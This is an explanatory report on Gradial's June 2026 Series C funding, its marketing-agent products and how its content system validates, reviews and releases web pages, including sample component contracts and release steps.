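# Gradial's $65 million Series C: the company, its marketing agents and its $675 million valuation

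## What did Gradial announce in June 2026, and what kind of company is it?

Gradial is a Seattle software company that sells AI agents to the marketing departments of large corporations. Once someone has decided what a web page or email should say, the agents build it, check it, send it for approval and publish it, all inside software the customer already owns. On June 17, 2026, Gradial (2026) announced that it had raised $65 million in a Series C round. Insight Partners, a software investment firm, led the round, and earlier backers VMG Partners, Madrona and PruVen Capital invested again.

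Axios reported the deal on June 18 in *Gradial raises $65M for agentic marketing*, based on an interview with Gradial's chief executive, Doug Tallmadge. It said Gradial had about 100 employees and planned to spend the money on hiring in engineering, sales and marketing. It also reported a valuation of $675 million, which Gradial left out of its own announcement. The Seattle technology site GeekWire credited the figure to Axios. The Next Web, in *Gradial raises $65M to be the ‘AI glue’ for enterprise marketing* (2026), and SiliconANGLE, in *Agentic marketing AI startup Gradial grabs $65M in fresh funding* (2026), gave the same figure and credited Axios with breaking the news. The valuation therefore seems to have a single published source, and Axios did not say who supplied it. The figure is probably right, since Tallmadge was talking to Axios about the deal.

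A startup usually sells new shares to investors in stages. The first sizeable sale is the seed round and later rounds are lettered in order, so the Series C is Gradial's fourth. By convention, a Series C company has a product that customers pay for and wants capital to sell more of it, whereas a seed-stage company may still be working out what to build. The lead investor negotiates the share price, and the others mostly accept it. Investors paid Gradial $65 million in this round. The $675 million valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid for the company.

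Gradial also reported that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had grown more than tenfold in twelve months, but did not give the amount. ARR is what a company's current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed. A customer that signs a three-year contract for $900,000 adds $300,000 to ARR, even if it has paid almost nothing yet. Accounting standards do not define ARR, and companies differ over whether to count, for example, a pilot project or a contract that has not started.

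### What Gradial sells

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out a task in several steps, using other programs as tools. If a bank wants to change an interest rate on forty pages of its website, a simple chatbot can write the new sentence, but an agent with access to the right programs can also add it to each page, check the result and send it to whoever has to approve it.

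The main one of those programs for a marketing team is the content management system (CMS), where a company builds, stores and publishes its web pages. Large companies use systems such as Adobe Experience Manager and Sitecore. An employee fills in forms and arranges ready-made blocks, and the CMS turns them into a live page. In the press release for its seed round in February 2024, Gradial said that these systems grow bulky with age and need experienced users, so even a routine update takes several handoffs. Companies usually also have a digital asset management system (DAM), a library of approved images, videos and other media where someone building a page can look for the current logo or a photograph the company has the right to use. Pictures have to be labelled before anyone can find them there, and labelling is one of the chores Gradial gives its agents.

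A large company has many more such systems, for designs, work requests, customer records and data. Axios listed Adobe, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Databricks among those that Gradial's agents connect to. Gradial calls all the steps between a marketing request and the published content the "content supply chain". It presents its product as orchestration, which means coordinating agents and tools so that one piece of work passes through several systems. Software vendors are adding AI to their own products, but Tallmadge argued to Axios that a customer should have one agent for the whole workflow rather than a separate one for each step, and that Gradial could be "the AI glue that makes it all work together".

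### Founders and early history

Gradial started in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. The company now lists four founders, all Dartmouth College graduates. Tallmadge was a software engineering manager at SpaceX, where he worked on the Starlink satellite internet service. Deip Kumar, the chief technology officer, also worked on Starlink and spent time at Microsoft. Anish Chadalavada, the chief growth officer, was an AI strategy manager at Microsoft and then an investor at Point72 Ventures, a venture capital firm. Anup Chamrajnagar, the chief operating officer, also came from Point72.

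Short descriptions of Gradial's four founders tend to leave out that half of them came from finance. The Next Web introduced all four as former SpaceX and Microsoft engineers. In its June announcement, Gradial credits the founding to "SpaceX engineers building Starlink", which fits two of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is more accurate in its customer story *How Gradial built the first agentic AI platform*, which describes Starlink engineers and finance and strategy professionals.

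The number of founders varies from three to five across sources, mostly depending on their date. In February 2024, Gradial named Tallmadge, Chadalavada and Kumar in its seed release, as did VentureBeat, GeekWire and the lead investor, Madrona, in *Investing in Gradial*. By March 2025, Gradial (2025) was listing Chamrajnagar as a fourth founder. He is now chief operating officer, the job Chadalavada held in February 2024. It is unclear whether Chamrajnagar was there in 2023 and went unmentioned, or joined later and was given the founder title. *Harnessing Agentic Marketing for the Enterprise*, Madrona's post on the Series C, adds a fifth founder, "Vikas". This must be Vikas Kamran, who became Gradial's president in August 2025. When Gradial (2025) hired him, it called him an early advisor who had helped to shape the platform, and it wrote in a companion post that he had done so "from day one".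 Gradial did not call him a founder in either text, so four is the safest count.

GeekWire noted in 2024 that Gradial was previously called Pano AI, and SiliconANGLE gives its official name as Panorama Artificial Intelligence Corp. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/021* (2026) also lists the stylised word "gradial" under Panorama's name, for marketing services, business intelligence and data entry.

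Gradial's description of its product has changed much more. The seed release described a startup "building a modern content management system" and offering marketers a copilot, an assistant that works alongside a person. GeekWire explained at the time that a user typed a request in ordinary sentences, and the software built a website or campaign from it or transferred a design from Figma or Canva to the company's site. Another tool, which the later funding announcements don't mention, let sales staff query customer records. In March 2025 the company was selling "AI agents" for marketing operations tasks, including ticket routing and compliance checks. By January 2026, in a blog post on its Series B, Gradial (2026) was calling its product an "agentic marketing platform".

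In that post, the company also says that content creation was in fashion in 2023, but customers said their real trouble was execution, which "has been the focus since day 1". This is partly fair. Chadalavada was already telling GeekWire in 2024 that getting content through the CMS took up marketers' time, and the first product worked through a CMS the customer already had. But the 2024 release also promoted generative text and image models for making brand-aligned content, so the early pitch was broader than the company now says.

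In June 2026 the label changed again, to a "system of work" that combines the agents with what Gradial calls agentic content infrastructure, a cloud system that stores a brand's content and assets, along with the background information the agents need. The line about a modern CMS had little basis in 2024, when the product depended on other firms' systems. It fits the new infrastructure better, since that stores the content itself.

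### Four rounds and three totals

In a little over two years, Gradial has announced four funding rounds and grown from seven people to about 100.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors named | Staff at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2024 | $5.4 million | Madrona | General Advance, Outsiders Fund, Space Capital | 7 |
| Series A | March 2025 | $13 million | Madrona | PruVen Capital, General Advance, Outsiders Fund, DLA Piper | 20 |
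| Series B | December 2025 | $35 million | VMG Partners | Madrona, PruVen Capital | about 50 |
| Series C | June 2026 | $65 million | Insight Partners | VMG Partners, Madrona, PruVen Capital | about 100 |

Some published accounts differ from the table. GeekWire's report on the Series B placed the Series A in May 2025, but Gradial's press release is dated March 17. Madrona's post on the Series B, *Making AI Agents Work*, fits the earlier date because it puts the two rounds just under nine months apart. GeekWire's report also put Gradial's valuation at $350 million, so the reported valuation nearly doubled between December and June. The trade journalist Nicastro (2026) wrote in *Gradial Lands $65M Series C for Agentic Marketing Platform* that VMG "also" led the Series B, which could suggest that it led the Series C.

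Gradial announced that it had raised "over $110M in the past 16 months". That period goes back to February 2025 and covers the last three rounds, which total $113 million. With the seed round, the four announced rounds in the table total $118.4 million, but Axios reported that the company had raised more than $120 million.

The last gap most likely dates from the Series B, when Gradial (2025) and DLA Piper (2025), the law firm that advised on the round, both gave the company's total funding as $55 million. The three rounds announced by then add up to only $53.4 million. Adding the $65 million Series C to the company's figure gives $120 million. The missing $1.6 million could be rounding, or a small early investment that Gradial never announced. Madrona's post *Gradial’s Series A* does call Madrona's previous investment "pre-seed", but Madrona had called it a seed round a year earlier, so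 this may just be loose wording. The total traceable to announced rounds is $118.4 million.

Several of the parties in this record have ties to one another. DLA Piper bought shares in the Series A, advised Gradial on the Series B and represents it in the British trade mark filing. The press contact on Gradial's seed release had a Madrona email address, as did one of the two contacts on its Series A release. Such ties are not unusual, since investors often lend young companies staff and services, but they mean that a claim appearing in both a Madrona post and a Gradial release should not count as two confirmations.

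### Customers and partners

Gradial named six customers in its June announcement: AWS, the insurer Prudential, the mobile operator T-Mobile, the investment manager Vanguard, the health-care group Kaiser Permanente and US Bank. Axios listed the same six. Madrona also listed Cisco in its Series C post and Microsoft in its earlier Series B post, but Gradial named neither in June.

Gradial has described its work for three of the six customers. In its January post, it said it was helping AWS redesign thousands of pages and move them between content systems, T-Mobile launch campaigns faster, and Prudential personalise content on a larger scale. In the June announcement, it named Vanguard, Kaiser Permanente and US Bank without describing its work for them. A listed customer could have a company-wide contract or a single team with a trial budget, and Gradial did not publish contract sizes. The closest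 information is Madrona's remark in its Series A post that several large customers signed up in 2024 with six-figure ARR each, meaning at least $100,000 a year.

The customer list leans towards regulated industries. Tallmadge told Axios that some of the earliest adopters came from health care and financial services, and that they liked being able to write compliance rules into the workflow so that the agents apply them every time. AWS is both a customer and a supplier. Gradial runs mainly on AWS infrastructure and uses AI models from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, also featured Gradial in his keynote at AWS's annual conference in the week of the Series B.

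Older lists of Gradial's customers may include partners. The Series A release named AWS, Adobe, Merkle, EPAM Systems, Slalom and Infogain together as "customers and partners". Most of these are agencies or consultancies that do marketing and technology work for other companies, and Adobe makes the software that many of Gradial's customers use. Gradial has since signed more such partners. Nicastro reports a November 2025 partnership with the marketing group Stagwell that lets Gradial sell to large companies through Stagwell. Martechvibe's *Perficient, Gradial Partner to Accelerate Agentic Marketing* describes another with the consultancy Perficient, which had already used Gradial's software to move clients' content between systems. The two firms now plan to develop products together and share the intellectual property.

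### The board, and news since June

With the Series C, Teddie Wardi, a managing director at Insight Partners, joined Gradial's board. Madrona announced this in its own post and also mentioned the "recent addition" of Sunny Gupta, who founded Apptio, a Seattle-area business software company. According to GeekWire, Apptio went public in 2016, the private equity firm Vista bought it for $1.9 billion in 2019, and IBM later bought it for $4.6 billion. The new directors bring experience of selling software to large companies, but Madrona already had ties to both. It had invested in Apptio and had worked with Insight on other companies, including the software maker Smartsheet.

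Gradial began building up its sales side before the June round. In August 2025, it hired Kamran and Richard Rocca, who joined as vice president of sales from Adobe, where he had spent more than a decade on the largest corporate accounts. On September 10, 2026, Gradial announced on its *Blog* that Lynn Girotto, who had been chief marketing officer at three companies, was joining in the same role. Stiffler (2026) reported the hire four days later in *Tech Moves*, GeekWire's column on appointments. Product updates followed on September 28, including a test version of a connection to Salesforce Commerce Cloud, which companies use to run online shops. As of early December 2026, Gradial has not announced another funding round since June.

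## How does a marketing request become a published page, with and without Gradial?

Suppose a marketing manager at a large company wants a new web page for an autumn campaign, with a headline, a big photograph, some text and a sign-up form. A small business could publish the page the same afternoon, but at a large company it will probably take weeks, mostly because many people handle it in turn and each has other work to do first.

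### The page without agents

The manager starts with a brief covering the campaign's purpose, its audience and what the page has to contain. *From hours to minutes* (2026), an April article on AWS's machine learning blog about the system its marketing team built with Gradial, describes what happens next. At AWS, the brief leads to a kickoff call with the digital and operations teams, and the request then joins a backlog. Many companies keep this backlog in ticketing software such as Jira, where each request is a "ticket" with an owner and a status. Questions go back and forth until the request is clear enough to work on.

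A designer lays out the page in a program such as Figma, while a copywriter drafts the words in a separate document. The words don't always fit the layout. *Delivering AI powered Content Operations with Adobe, Gradial, and Amazon Web Services*, by two AWS employees and two of Gradial's founders, describes how this happens when an old page is moved into a new design. The old text may not fit, so the copy team revises it, a designer signs off, and there are several rounds of comments. Meanwhile, someone has to find a suitable photograph in the company's DAM or get a new one made.

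Then a content author builds the page in the CMS. The author can't simply copy the design across, because a CMS page consists of ready-made blocks called components. Chamrajnagar, Gradial's chief operating officer, and Raman, who works for AWS, write in *Powering Enterprise Content Ops with Gradial and Amazon Nova* that a typical page needs hundreds of records in the CMS, all in the right categories. If the design needs something no existing component can show, such as a price calculator, the request goes to engineers, who have their own backlog.

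Most of the checks come after that. Reviewers check the copy and design, test the links and make sure search engines can interpret the page. An accessibility check covers visitors who use screen readers or have poor sight. Someone compares the page with the brand guidelines, the legal department approves any claims and disclaimers, and the people who asked for the page sign it off before it goes live. In its January post, Gradial counted ten jobs in this chain, although it named seven and grouped the rest as "several other approvals, workflows, agencies, and third parties". Writing about AWS's annual conference, Gradial (2025) said a new page takes up to 20 steps.

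### Late faults and long waits

Leaving the checks until the end causes delays. AWS gives the example of a marketer who spends hours assembling a page, then finds that an image fails the accessibility standards. On the campaign page, the designer might have put small white text over a pale sky. WCAG, the main accessibility standard, requires a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. The designer would then have to darken the picture, someone would have to put the new version in the DAM, the content author would have to swap it in, and the accessibility reviewer would have to check it again. The creative reviewers may also want to see the changed picture. Each step is easy, but the page has to wait in somebody's queue each time. AWS puts the delay at hours or even days.

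An unfinished page can also hold up other work. Gradial says in its product documentation that lawyers won't review a page until the disclaimer is final, and that regional versions can't start until the main page is approved.

AWS's customer story, *How Gradial built the first agentic AI platform*, gives the fullest set of durations. Large companies typically need 3–4 days for a simple update, such as changing an image, and 4–6 weeks for a new page. A seasonal campaign might take up to 1,700 hours. AWS gives no source for these figures, but they probably came from Gradial, because the story quotes only Chamrajnagar and Gradial used the same day and week figures in its conference post. Both companies benefit if the old process looks slow, since Gradial sells a faster one and AWS sells the computing it runs on. If the figures are right, replacing the failed photograph could delay the campaign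 page by 3–4 days.

The days and weeks include waiting time, whereas the 1,700 hours are labour, equal to about ten months of full-time work for one person. The total is believable for a campaign with many versions of each page. Chamrajnagar says some companies write for more than 500 kinds of customer. At four hours of CMS work per page, making one page for each of 500 kinds would take 2,000 hours.

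Other figures for how long a new page takes vary widely. In Gradial's January post, marketers complain that a page takes at least two weeks and at least ten people. Gradial's earlier joint article with AWS gives five weeks or more for a company's busiest pages. At Avalara, a tax software company, a page took about 4.5 days to go from Jira ticket to live site before the company used Gradial, according to Gradial's *Turn Jira tickets into publish-ready pages*. Much of the variation probably comes from when each measurement starts. Avalara's figure starts with the ticket and covers repeatable pages built on a template, while the longer ones seem to include design and copywriting.

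Building the page takes much less time than any of these durations. AWS says a marketer needed up to four hours to configure a page in the CMS. A page that takes 4–6 weeks is in progress for 160 to 240 working hours, so assembly accounts for at most 2.5% of that time. The rest is other people's work and waiting. AWS's statement that assembly is "where most of the time is spent" may be true of the marketer's own labour, but it can't be true of the total time if a page takes weeks. An agent that built the page instantly and changed nothing else would save at most half a day.

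For a company that publishes as much as AWS, though, the labour alone is considerable. AWS makes around 10,000 new web pages a year, its chief marketing officer, Julia White, said in a July 2026 interview (The Current, *AWS CMO Julia White on using AI agents ‘to become more human’*). She said each page used to take four to four and a half hours of copying content between systems, checking templates, testing links and publishing. That comes to at least 40,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time jobs. The estimate is rough because the reported time per page varies. Gradial's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026) gives one to four hours for configuring a page at AWS, while Gradial's AWS customer story (2026), published a month earlier, gives roughly ten hours for creating one.

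### The same page through AWS's system

AWS's marketing technology team built its system with Gradial and had it in production before the April article came out. Five AWS employees and two Gradial employees wrote the article. A marketer describes the page in ordinary language, and the software handles the request in four stages.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The marketer's request | A list of the components the page needs |
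| Assembly | That list, plus the text and images | A page layout, with settings for each component |
| Checking, during assembly | The content so far, plus AWS's rules | Faults for the marketer to fix in the same session |
| Creation | Structured instructions describing the page | A page in the CMS, ready for the usual publishing process |

In the first stage, a language model interprets the marketer's request. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies. For the campaign page, the model has to match "a big photo with the headline on it" to a banner component and "somewhere to sign up" to a form. This used to require someone who knew the CMS well.

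Gradial's agents then choose the components, arrange them and fill in their settings. AWS does not explain how the agents know which components its website has. In its general documentation, Gradial describes a method based on "Golden Pages", model pages that contain good examples of everything a given page type can include. The software breaks each Golden Page into patterns and stores them in a library, with a record of how each one is put together. To add a banner, an agent can take the banner pattern from the library and put in new content.

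The third stage runs alongside the second and relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. AWS explains in *Unlocking the power of Model Context Protocol (MCP) on AWS* that an MCP client is an AI application that needs those tools or data, and an MCP server is a program that gives access to a particular source. The server connects Gradial to AWS's own content-quality services, which test the page against rules on search, accessibility, brand and compliance. If the white text on the photograph is too faint, the marketer finds out while the page is still being built and can change it then. The designer, the DAM and the reviewers may still be needed if the photograph itself needs work, but nobody has spent hours on a page that then fails the tests.

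This design also lets AWS keep its rules in its own systems. If AWS changes a brand guideline, it can update its quality service, and Gradial's agents will get the new rule the next time they run a check. AWS has not published the rules or said how many faults the checks miss.

In the last stage, Gradial sends a structured description of the page to a proxy, a program that passes requests between two others. The CMS creates the page from that description and applies its normal publishing controls. An agent could instead operate the CMS through a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms as a person would. Structured instructions are usually more dependable, because buttons can move and because a CMS can reject instructions that break its page rules.

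AWS does not name the CMS in the article. It may be Adobe Experience Manager, which Adobe's listing for a conference session, *Marketing at the Speed of Thought*, names as the destination for the pages Gradial was helping AWS to move. AWS is also unclear about approval. It writes that the CMS still has a role in governing publication, but also that the proxy reduces the need for "manual authorization before publication", which could be a slip for "manual authoring". White told The Current that a human reviews the pages.

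AWS wanted to fix four problems: slow assembly, late quality checks, delays between teams, and dependence on engineers for new components. The system directly addresses slow assembly and late checks. It should also reduce delays between teams, because marketers can build pages without waiting for a CMS specialist and fewer faults reach the reviewers. It seems to do little about the dependence on engineers, because the agents assemble components that already exist. The brief, the kickoff call and the final sign-off also remain. AWS reports that assembly now takes about ten minutes, but gives no new figure for the time from brief to live page, where most of the delay was.

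### An ordinary ticket

Gradial's other customers may use a different arrangement. In its documentation, Gradial describes a more general process that starts earlier and covers more systems. The campaign request can arrive as a Jira ticket. An agent reads it, works out which systems are involved, and collects the photograph from the DAM along with the brand rules and the templates for that type of page. It builds the page and runs the checks, and a person then reviews the result unless the customer has chosen automatic approval for that kind of task. The software then updates the ticket and records what it did.

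Vague tickets cause problems for agents as well as people. Gradial says its software flags missing requirements before it starts building and leaves the decision to a human. According to Gradial's *Turn approved briefs and designs into governed CMS drafts*, if the site has no suitable component, the software tells the team "instead of inventing a component". The request for a price calculator would therefore still go to the engineers, though they might hear about it sooner.

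Gradial offers four ways to create a new page in Adobe Experience Manager. The easiest and most common is to copy an existing page and replace its content. A customer can also build from stored patterns, a written document or a Figma design. With a document or a design, the agent first produces a blueprint showing which component will hold each piece of content. Someone checks the blueprint before the software creates the page.

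Gradial rates the Figma method as the most advanced of the four. A Figma file shows what a page should look like but doesn't specify which CMS components would produce that look. The agent has to match them by appearance, and two components can look alike while behaving differently. Gradial calls the human check of this matching "critical" and says the method "often requires iteration". It also advises customers to choose only the patterns a page needs, because too many can overload the agent's context, the material the model works from. These instructions are more modest than Gradial's marketing, and probably more accurate. A page that resembles an existing one should be quick, and an original design will take some revision.

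A campaign usually involves more than one page. Gradial sells a feature called Workflows that reads a campaign brief and proposes a list of tasks, each with an owner and any prerequisites. The owner can be an agent or an employee. A manager can change the plan before work starts. If the campaign runs in three countries, the software can wait until the main page is approved and then build all three regional pages at once. Automated and human reviewers can work at the same time, but the next step waits for both. Workflows is meant to reduce the time work spends waiting between people, which is longer than the time spent assembling pages. Customers have to ask Gradial to switch the feature on, and Gradial's documentation for it includes no customer results.

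### Why different models do different jobs

Gradial uses several language models because its tasks differ in difficulty and volume. Chamrajnagar told AWS that Gradial wanted to "use efficiency where we need it, use power when we need it". Filling in hundreds of CMS records for one page is easy but repetitive, so small differences in price or speed add up. There are fewer judgments to make about whether a sentence on interest rates breaks a compliance rule, but each one takes more careful reasoning.

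AWS says in its customer story that Gradial uses Amazon's Nova models for routine authoring, such as turning a Jira ticket into an update in Adobe Experience Manager. It uses Anthropic's Claude models for quality checks, governance and optimization. By the end of 2025, Gradial was also using Nova to help marketers write copy and templated emails in the email marketing programs Marketo and Salesforce Marketing Cloud.

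Chamrajnagar and Raman say Gradial compared models for reading Figma designs and put Nova Pro, one of the larger Nova models, into production because it recognised images faster and more cheaply than alternatives of similar quality. They say Nova also performed about as well as other models at creating and categorising web content, but cost less. They don't name the other models or publish the test results. AWS adds that Gradial achieved "35% optimization and up to 50% more efficiency" with Nova, but doesn't explain what either number measures.

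Using one company's model to write and another's to check may also help catch mistakes, since two different models are less likely to make the same one, though Gradial doesn't give this as a reason. The roles aren't strictly separate, because AWS names both Claude and Nova as the models that interpret marketers' requests in its own system.

Amazon makes Nova and contributed to most of these accounts, so they were likely to favour it. They are also about a year old, which is a long time for language models. Bedrock lets Gradial switch models with few changes to its own code, and it may well have switched since. Even if the models change, Gradial is likely to keep using cheap ones for bulk work and stronger ones for judgment.

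### Simulated customers

Gradial also uses AI to test pages by sending simulated visitors to a website. This was still a plan when Chamrajnagar and Raman wrote their article in 2025. They said Gradial had tried an early version of Nova Act, an Amazon model that operates a web browser, and "intends" to use it for what they called synthetic customers. By December 2025, Chamrajnagar was telling AWS that Gradial could already do this. His example was a company that wanted to know how 50 types of customer would look for its prices, what they would click on and how many clicks they would need.

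The feature is now a product called CX Optimizer, which Gradial switches on for customers who ask for it. A customer describes the kinds of people who visit its site, including their goals and frustrations. For each kind, an agent opens a real browser and tries to do what that person would do. On the campaign page, one agent might play a busy first-time visitor looking for the sign-up form. The agent notes each step and labels it positive, neutral, negative or frustrated. A run usually takes 15 to 60 minutes and ends with a score, a list of problems and suggested fixes. The customer can turn any suggestion into a task for Gradial's other agents. The tests also work on unpublished pages, so a team can check the campaign page before launch. Gradial's documentation for CX Optimizer does not mention Nova Act, so it is unclear whether the product still uses that model.

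This kind of test should be good at finding broken links, dead ends and forms that don't work, since those are facts about the site. The emotional labels are much weaker evidence, because they are a language model's predictions of how a person would feel, and Gradial offers no comparison with real visitors' reactions. Gradial also advises customers who change a site to rerun CX Optimizer afterwards to confirm that the change worked, but a better score would only show that the simulated visitors had an easier time. To find out whether more people signed up, the customer would have to look at its actual traffic.

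### The harness

In its post on the Series C, Madrona credits Gradial's rapid growth to its "harness". A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no access to a company's brand rules or CMS, and it doesn't store last week's corrections. The harness is the software around the model that supplies what it lacks. Madrona says the harness includes memory, context and connections to other programs, and that Gradial also builds its governance and brand guardrails there. For the campaign page, the harness would include the link to Jira, the library of page patterns, the brand rules, the checks and the pause for review.

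Keeping the rules outside the model lets Gradial replace a model without rebuilding everything else. It can also make some rules much harder to break. A model might overlook a written instruction not to publish without approval, but it can't publish if the harness withholds the publishing tool until someone approves. Madrona doesn't say which of Gradial's guardrails are hard limits like this and which are only instructions to the model.

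Gradial says its software also learns from use. It starts with the customer's brand guidelines and quality standards, and adjusts as employees review the agents' work. In the early stage, Gradial writes, "every review is input". Its overview doesn't explain how a correction becomes a rule, or whether anyone approves the rule first. This could matter when a reviewer shortens one headline to fit the page, because the software shouldn't treat that edit as a general preference for short headlines.

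As a customer, AWS owns part of what Madrona calls the harness. The quality rules are AWS's own, and its existing CMS still creates and publishes the page. Gradial can also handle creation and publishing with ACI, its newer content system.

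## How does Gradial's own content system check and release a page?

An agent that builds a web page needs to know which logo, brand guide and legal disclaimer are current, but a large company may have copies of each in several systems, with nothing to show which copy to use. Gradial's *Agentic Content Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper from May, describes brand guidelines in a 90-page PDF that nobody has updated since the last rebrand, approved images in three digital asset management systems, the current offer in a Jira ticket and the disclaimer in someone's inbox. An experienced employee would ask a colleague. An agent, according to Gradial, "picks one and is wrong". An agent may also pick the right one or ask, but one that edits thousands of pages can cause trouble even if it rarely guesses wrong.

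Gradial aims to keep one approved copy of everything in a single store, which it calls agentic content infrastructure (ACI). In the white paper, this store holds a company's brand voice, colours, images, policies, prices and customer data. It also absorbs much of the company's other marketing software, possibly including the CMSs that Gradial's agents work in today. In its documentation, Gradial describes a narrower product that stores, checks and publishes websites. Customers can use it only after Gradial switches it on.

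It is unclear how many customers use ACI. Gradial says the architecture is already in production at Fortune 500 companies, and cites AWS and T-Mobile among its examples. But AWS's system creates its pages in a CMS that AWS already had, so the AWS example doesn't show that AWS uses ACI.

### Content, code and the contract between them

In ACI, a page is a text file in JSON, a format that stores labelled values. The file names a layout, lists the components in each region of it, and contains the page's words and links. It usually doesn't specify fonts or spacing, which are set in the frontend, the code that turns the content into the page a visitor sees. The customer's developers maintain the frontend in the customer's own code repository, using Astro or Next.js, two common frameworks for building websites.

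ACI saves each change to the content as a new version and keeps the old ones. Gradial provides an export of this history that a customer can run without Gradial's hosted service. However, Gradial warns that a customer who owns the storage does not necessarily own every service and database around it.

A component contract connects the content to the code. It is a machine-readable rule stating what content a given part of a page accepts. Suppose a bank's homepage opens with a large banner that has a headline and a button. The two blocks below are illustrative. They follow the format in Gradial's *Frontend Contract*, but with fewer fields and an invented bank. The first is the banner's content:

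```json
{
  "$type": "component",
  "id": "hero",
  "component": "home_hero",
  "props": {
    "headline": "Savings that grow with you",
    "ctaLabel": "Open an account",
    "ctaHref": "/savings/"
  }
}
```

The second is the contract that this content has to satisfy:

```ts
defineComponentContract({
  id: "home_hero",
  props: z.object({
    headline: z.string().min(1),
    ctaLabel: z.string().min(1),
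    ctaHref: z.string().min(1)
  })
});
```

The contract uses Zod, a software library for checking data. For each field, `z.string()` requires text and `.min(1)` requires at least one character. The banner must therefore have a headline, a button label and a destination for the button. Gradial's full example also includes optional fields for a picture, a description and a short line above the headline.

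Now the bank asks an agent to advertise its new savings rate. The agent changes the headline to "Earn 4.5% on your savings". The new headline is text with at least one character, so it passes.

If the agent instead leaves the headline empty, perhaps because it misread the copy document, the line becomes `"headline": ""`. The check fails because the headline has no characters, and the error message gives the file and field at fault. The check would also fail if the agent deleted the line. A headline of a single space would pass, because a space counts as a character.

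The agent also gets written instructions. Gradial's *Agent-Ready Projects* includes a sample task for this kind of job, with instructions to change only the homepage file, keep the page and banner IDs, respect the contract and report the result of the check. Unlike the contract, these are instructions an agent could overlook.

### From a branch to the live site

The 4.5% headline has passed its contract, but it must still go through several steps before anyone outside the bank sees it. Programmers have long managed code similarly, with tools such as Git. The method probably suits agents too, since they can edit text files, run commands and read error messages without navigating a CMS's screens.

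The agent makes its change on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the website. Another team can edit the homepage on its own branch at the same time. If both change the headline, ACI reports a conflict and someone has to choose which headline to use.

ACI next validates the content by compiling it, which means checking it against a particular build of the frontend and preparing finished pages. According to Gradial, ACI first tests whether each file has the right structure, then whether it satisfies the contracts, and then whether the images and shared pieces it refers to exist. After that it works out the page addresses, applies any personalised versions and produces the output. Checking content and code together is useful when the code changes. If the bank's developers redesign the banner and limit headlines to 40 characters, compiling the site will show them every headline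 that is too long before the new banner goes live.

Reviewers can then open a preview, which shows the branch with the code it will use. They would notice, for example, if a valid headline ran to four lines on a phone and pushed the button off the screen. Gradial's *Preview* treats this visual check as separate from compilation, so a page that looks fine must still compile before release.

Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone "lands" the branch on `main`, where ACI keeps approved content. The next step is to promote the homepage file from `main` to `live`. Despite its name, `live` holds content selected for the next release, which visitors don't see yet. Because approval and selection are separate, the bank could approve a dozen changes in one week and publish only the headline on the day the new rate starts.

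Promoting some files without others can also cause mistakes. Suppose the agent also updated the savings terms in a footer that many pages share. If someone promotes the homepage without the footer, the new rate will appear above the old terms. Gradial's *CLI Reference*, which lists ACI's typed commands, says the software warns users when they select only some of the files that were approved together, but still lets them go ahead.

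ACI then stages a release. It compiles everything in `live` with the chosen code and stores the result as a complete site that nobody can alter. If the compile fails, the current site stays up. When someone activates the release, all new visits go to it at once, so no visitor gets a mixture of old and new pages. If a colleague has activated a different release in the meantime, the activation command stops without replacing it.

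If the headline turns out to be wrong, the bank can return the whole site to an earlier release without rebuilding it, but that would also undo every other change made since that release. To restore the headline alone, the bank can promote the older version of the homepage file and make a new release. Neither option helps a customer who has already opened an account because of the wrong rate.

### Choosing a version for each visitor

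The bank may want a different headline for people who have already shown interest in saving. In ACI, someone writes an overlay, a small file containing only what differs from the base page, which here would be the headline. ACI combines the overlay with the base page and checks the result against the same contract. An overlay can remove an optional field, but as Gradial's *Experiences and Overlays* explains, removing a required one makes the compile fail. Overlays for language and audience can also combine, so Spanish-speaking business customers could get their own version.

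The bank defines audiences to control who sees each version. Gradial's *Audiences and Segments* gives the example of an audience based on behaviour: visitors who have looked at the pricing page at least three times in the past seven days and have not asked for a demonstration. An audience can also depend only on the current visit, such as a campaign code in the link the visitor clicked. If a visitor belongs to several audiences, the one with the highest priority applies.

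When the visitor opens the homepage, the delivery system picks one of the versions that ACI compiled before the release. No language model writes a headline while the visitor waits. This limits personalisation to versions prepared in advance, but it lets the bank's reviewers read every version before a visitor sees it.

Visitors who match no audience or experiment get the base page. Gradial's *Personalization Architecture* lists other cases in which this happens:

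- ACI lacks a fact it needs, such as the visitor's location.
- Someone has disabled the audience or left it out of the current release.
- The selection does not lead to a valid version.
- The audience depends on past behaviour and the visitor has not consented to that use of their data.

Some browsers can send a signal, such as Global Privacy Control, asking sites to limit their use of personal data. When ACI receives such a signal, it does not use the visitor's identity, so behaviour-based versions are also unavailable. Gradial's *Collection and Consent* makes the customer responsible for setting up these controls in line with its privacy policy and the law.

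The base page therefore has to work for everyone. If the savings terms appeared only in the personalised versions, for example, a visitor who declined tracking would never see them.

### Can governance be a "build constraint"?

Gradial claims in its white paper that this design stops any page that breaks a rule, instead of relying on people to remember the rules. The paper's heading for this is "Governance as build constraint, not policy memo". According to Gradial, agents can't pick an unapproved colour because the approved ones are "the only set of colors that exist", and they can't create an unapproved layout because the build rejects it.

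The compiler rejects a page if it uses an unknown component, puts content in a region that the layout doesn't have, or leaves out a required region. The contracts control a page's parts much better than its overall effect, because agents can, according to Gradial, combine approved blocks into "arbitrary layouts". A page made entirely of valid blocks could still bury the savings terms under six photographs.

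Whether the colour rule holds depends on what the agent can edit. The banner's contract has no colour field, so an agent changing its content can't choose a colour. If developers want to offer a choice, they can limit the field to a list of approved names. But an agent that edits the frontend code can use any colour value. Gradial suggests "no raw color values" in its documentation as a rule that a team could enforce with a linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns. A similar Mozilla rule for Firefox code rejects a colour typed in as `#191919` and accepts a named one from the approved set. Gradial's claim about colours is therefore achievable, but for code somebody has to write the rule and make the build run it.

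Meaning is much harder to check. The contract accepted "Earn 4.5% on your savings" because it was text, and it would have accepted 45% as well. The bank could add stricter rules, though each would leave a gap:

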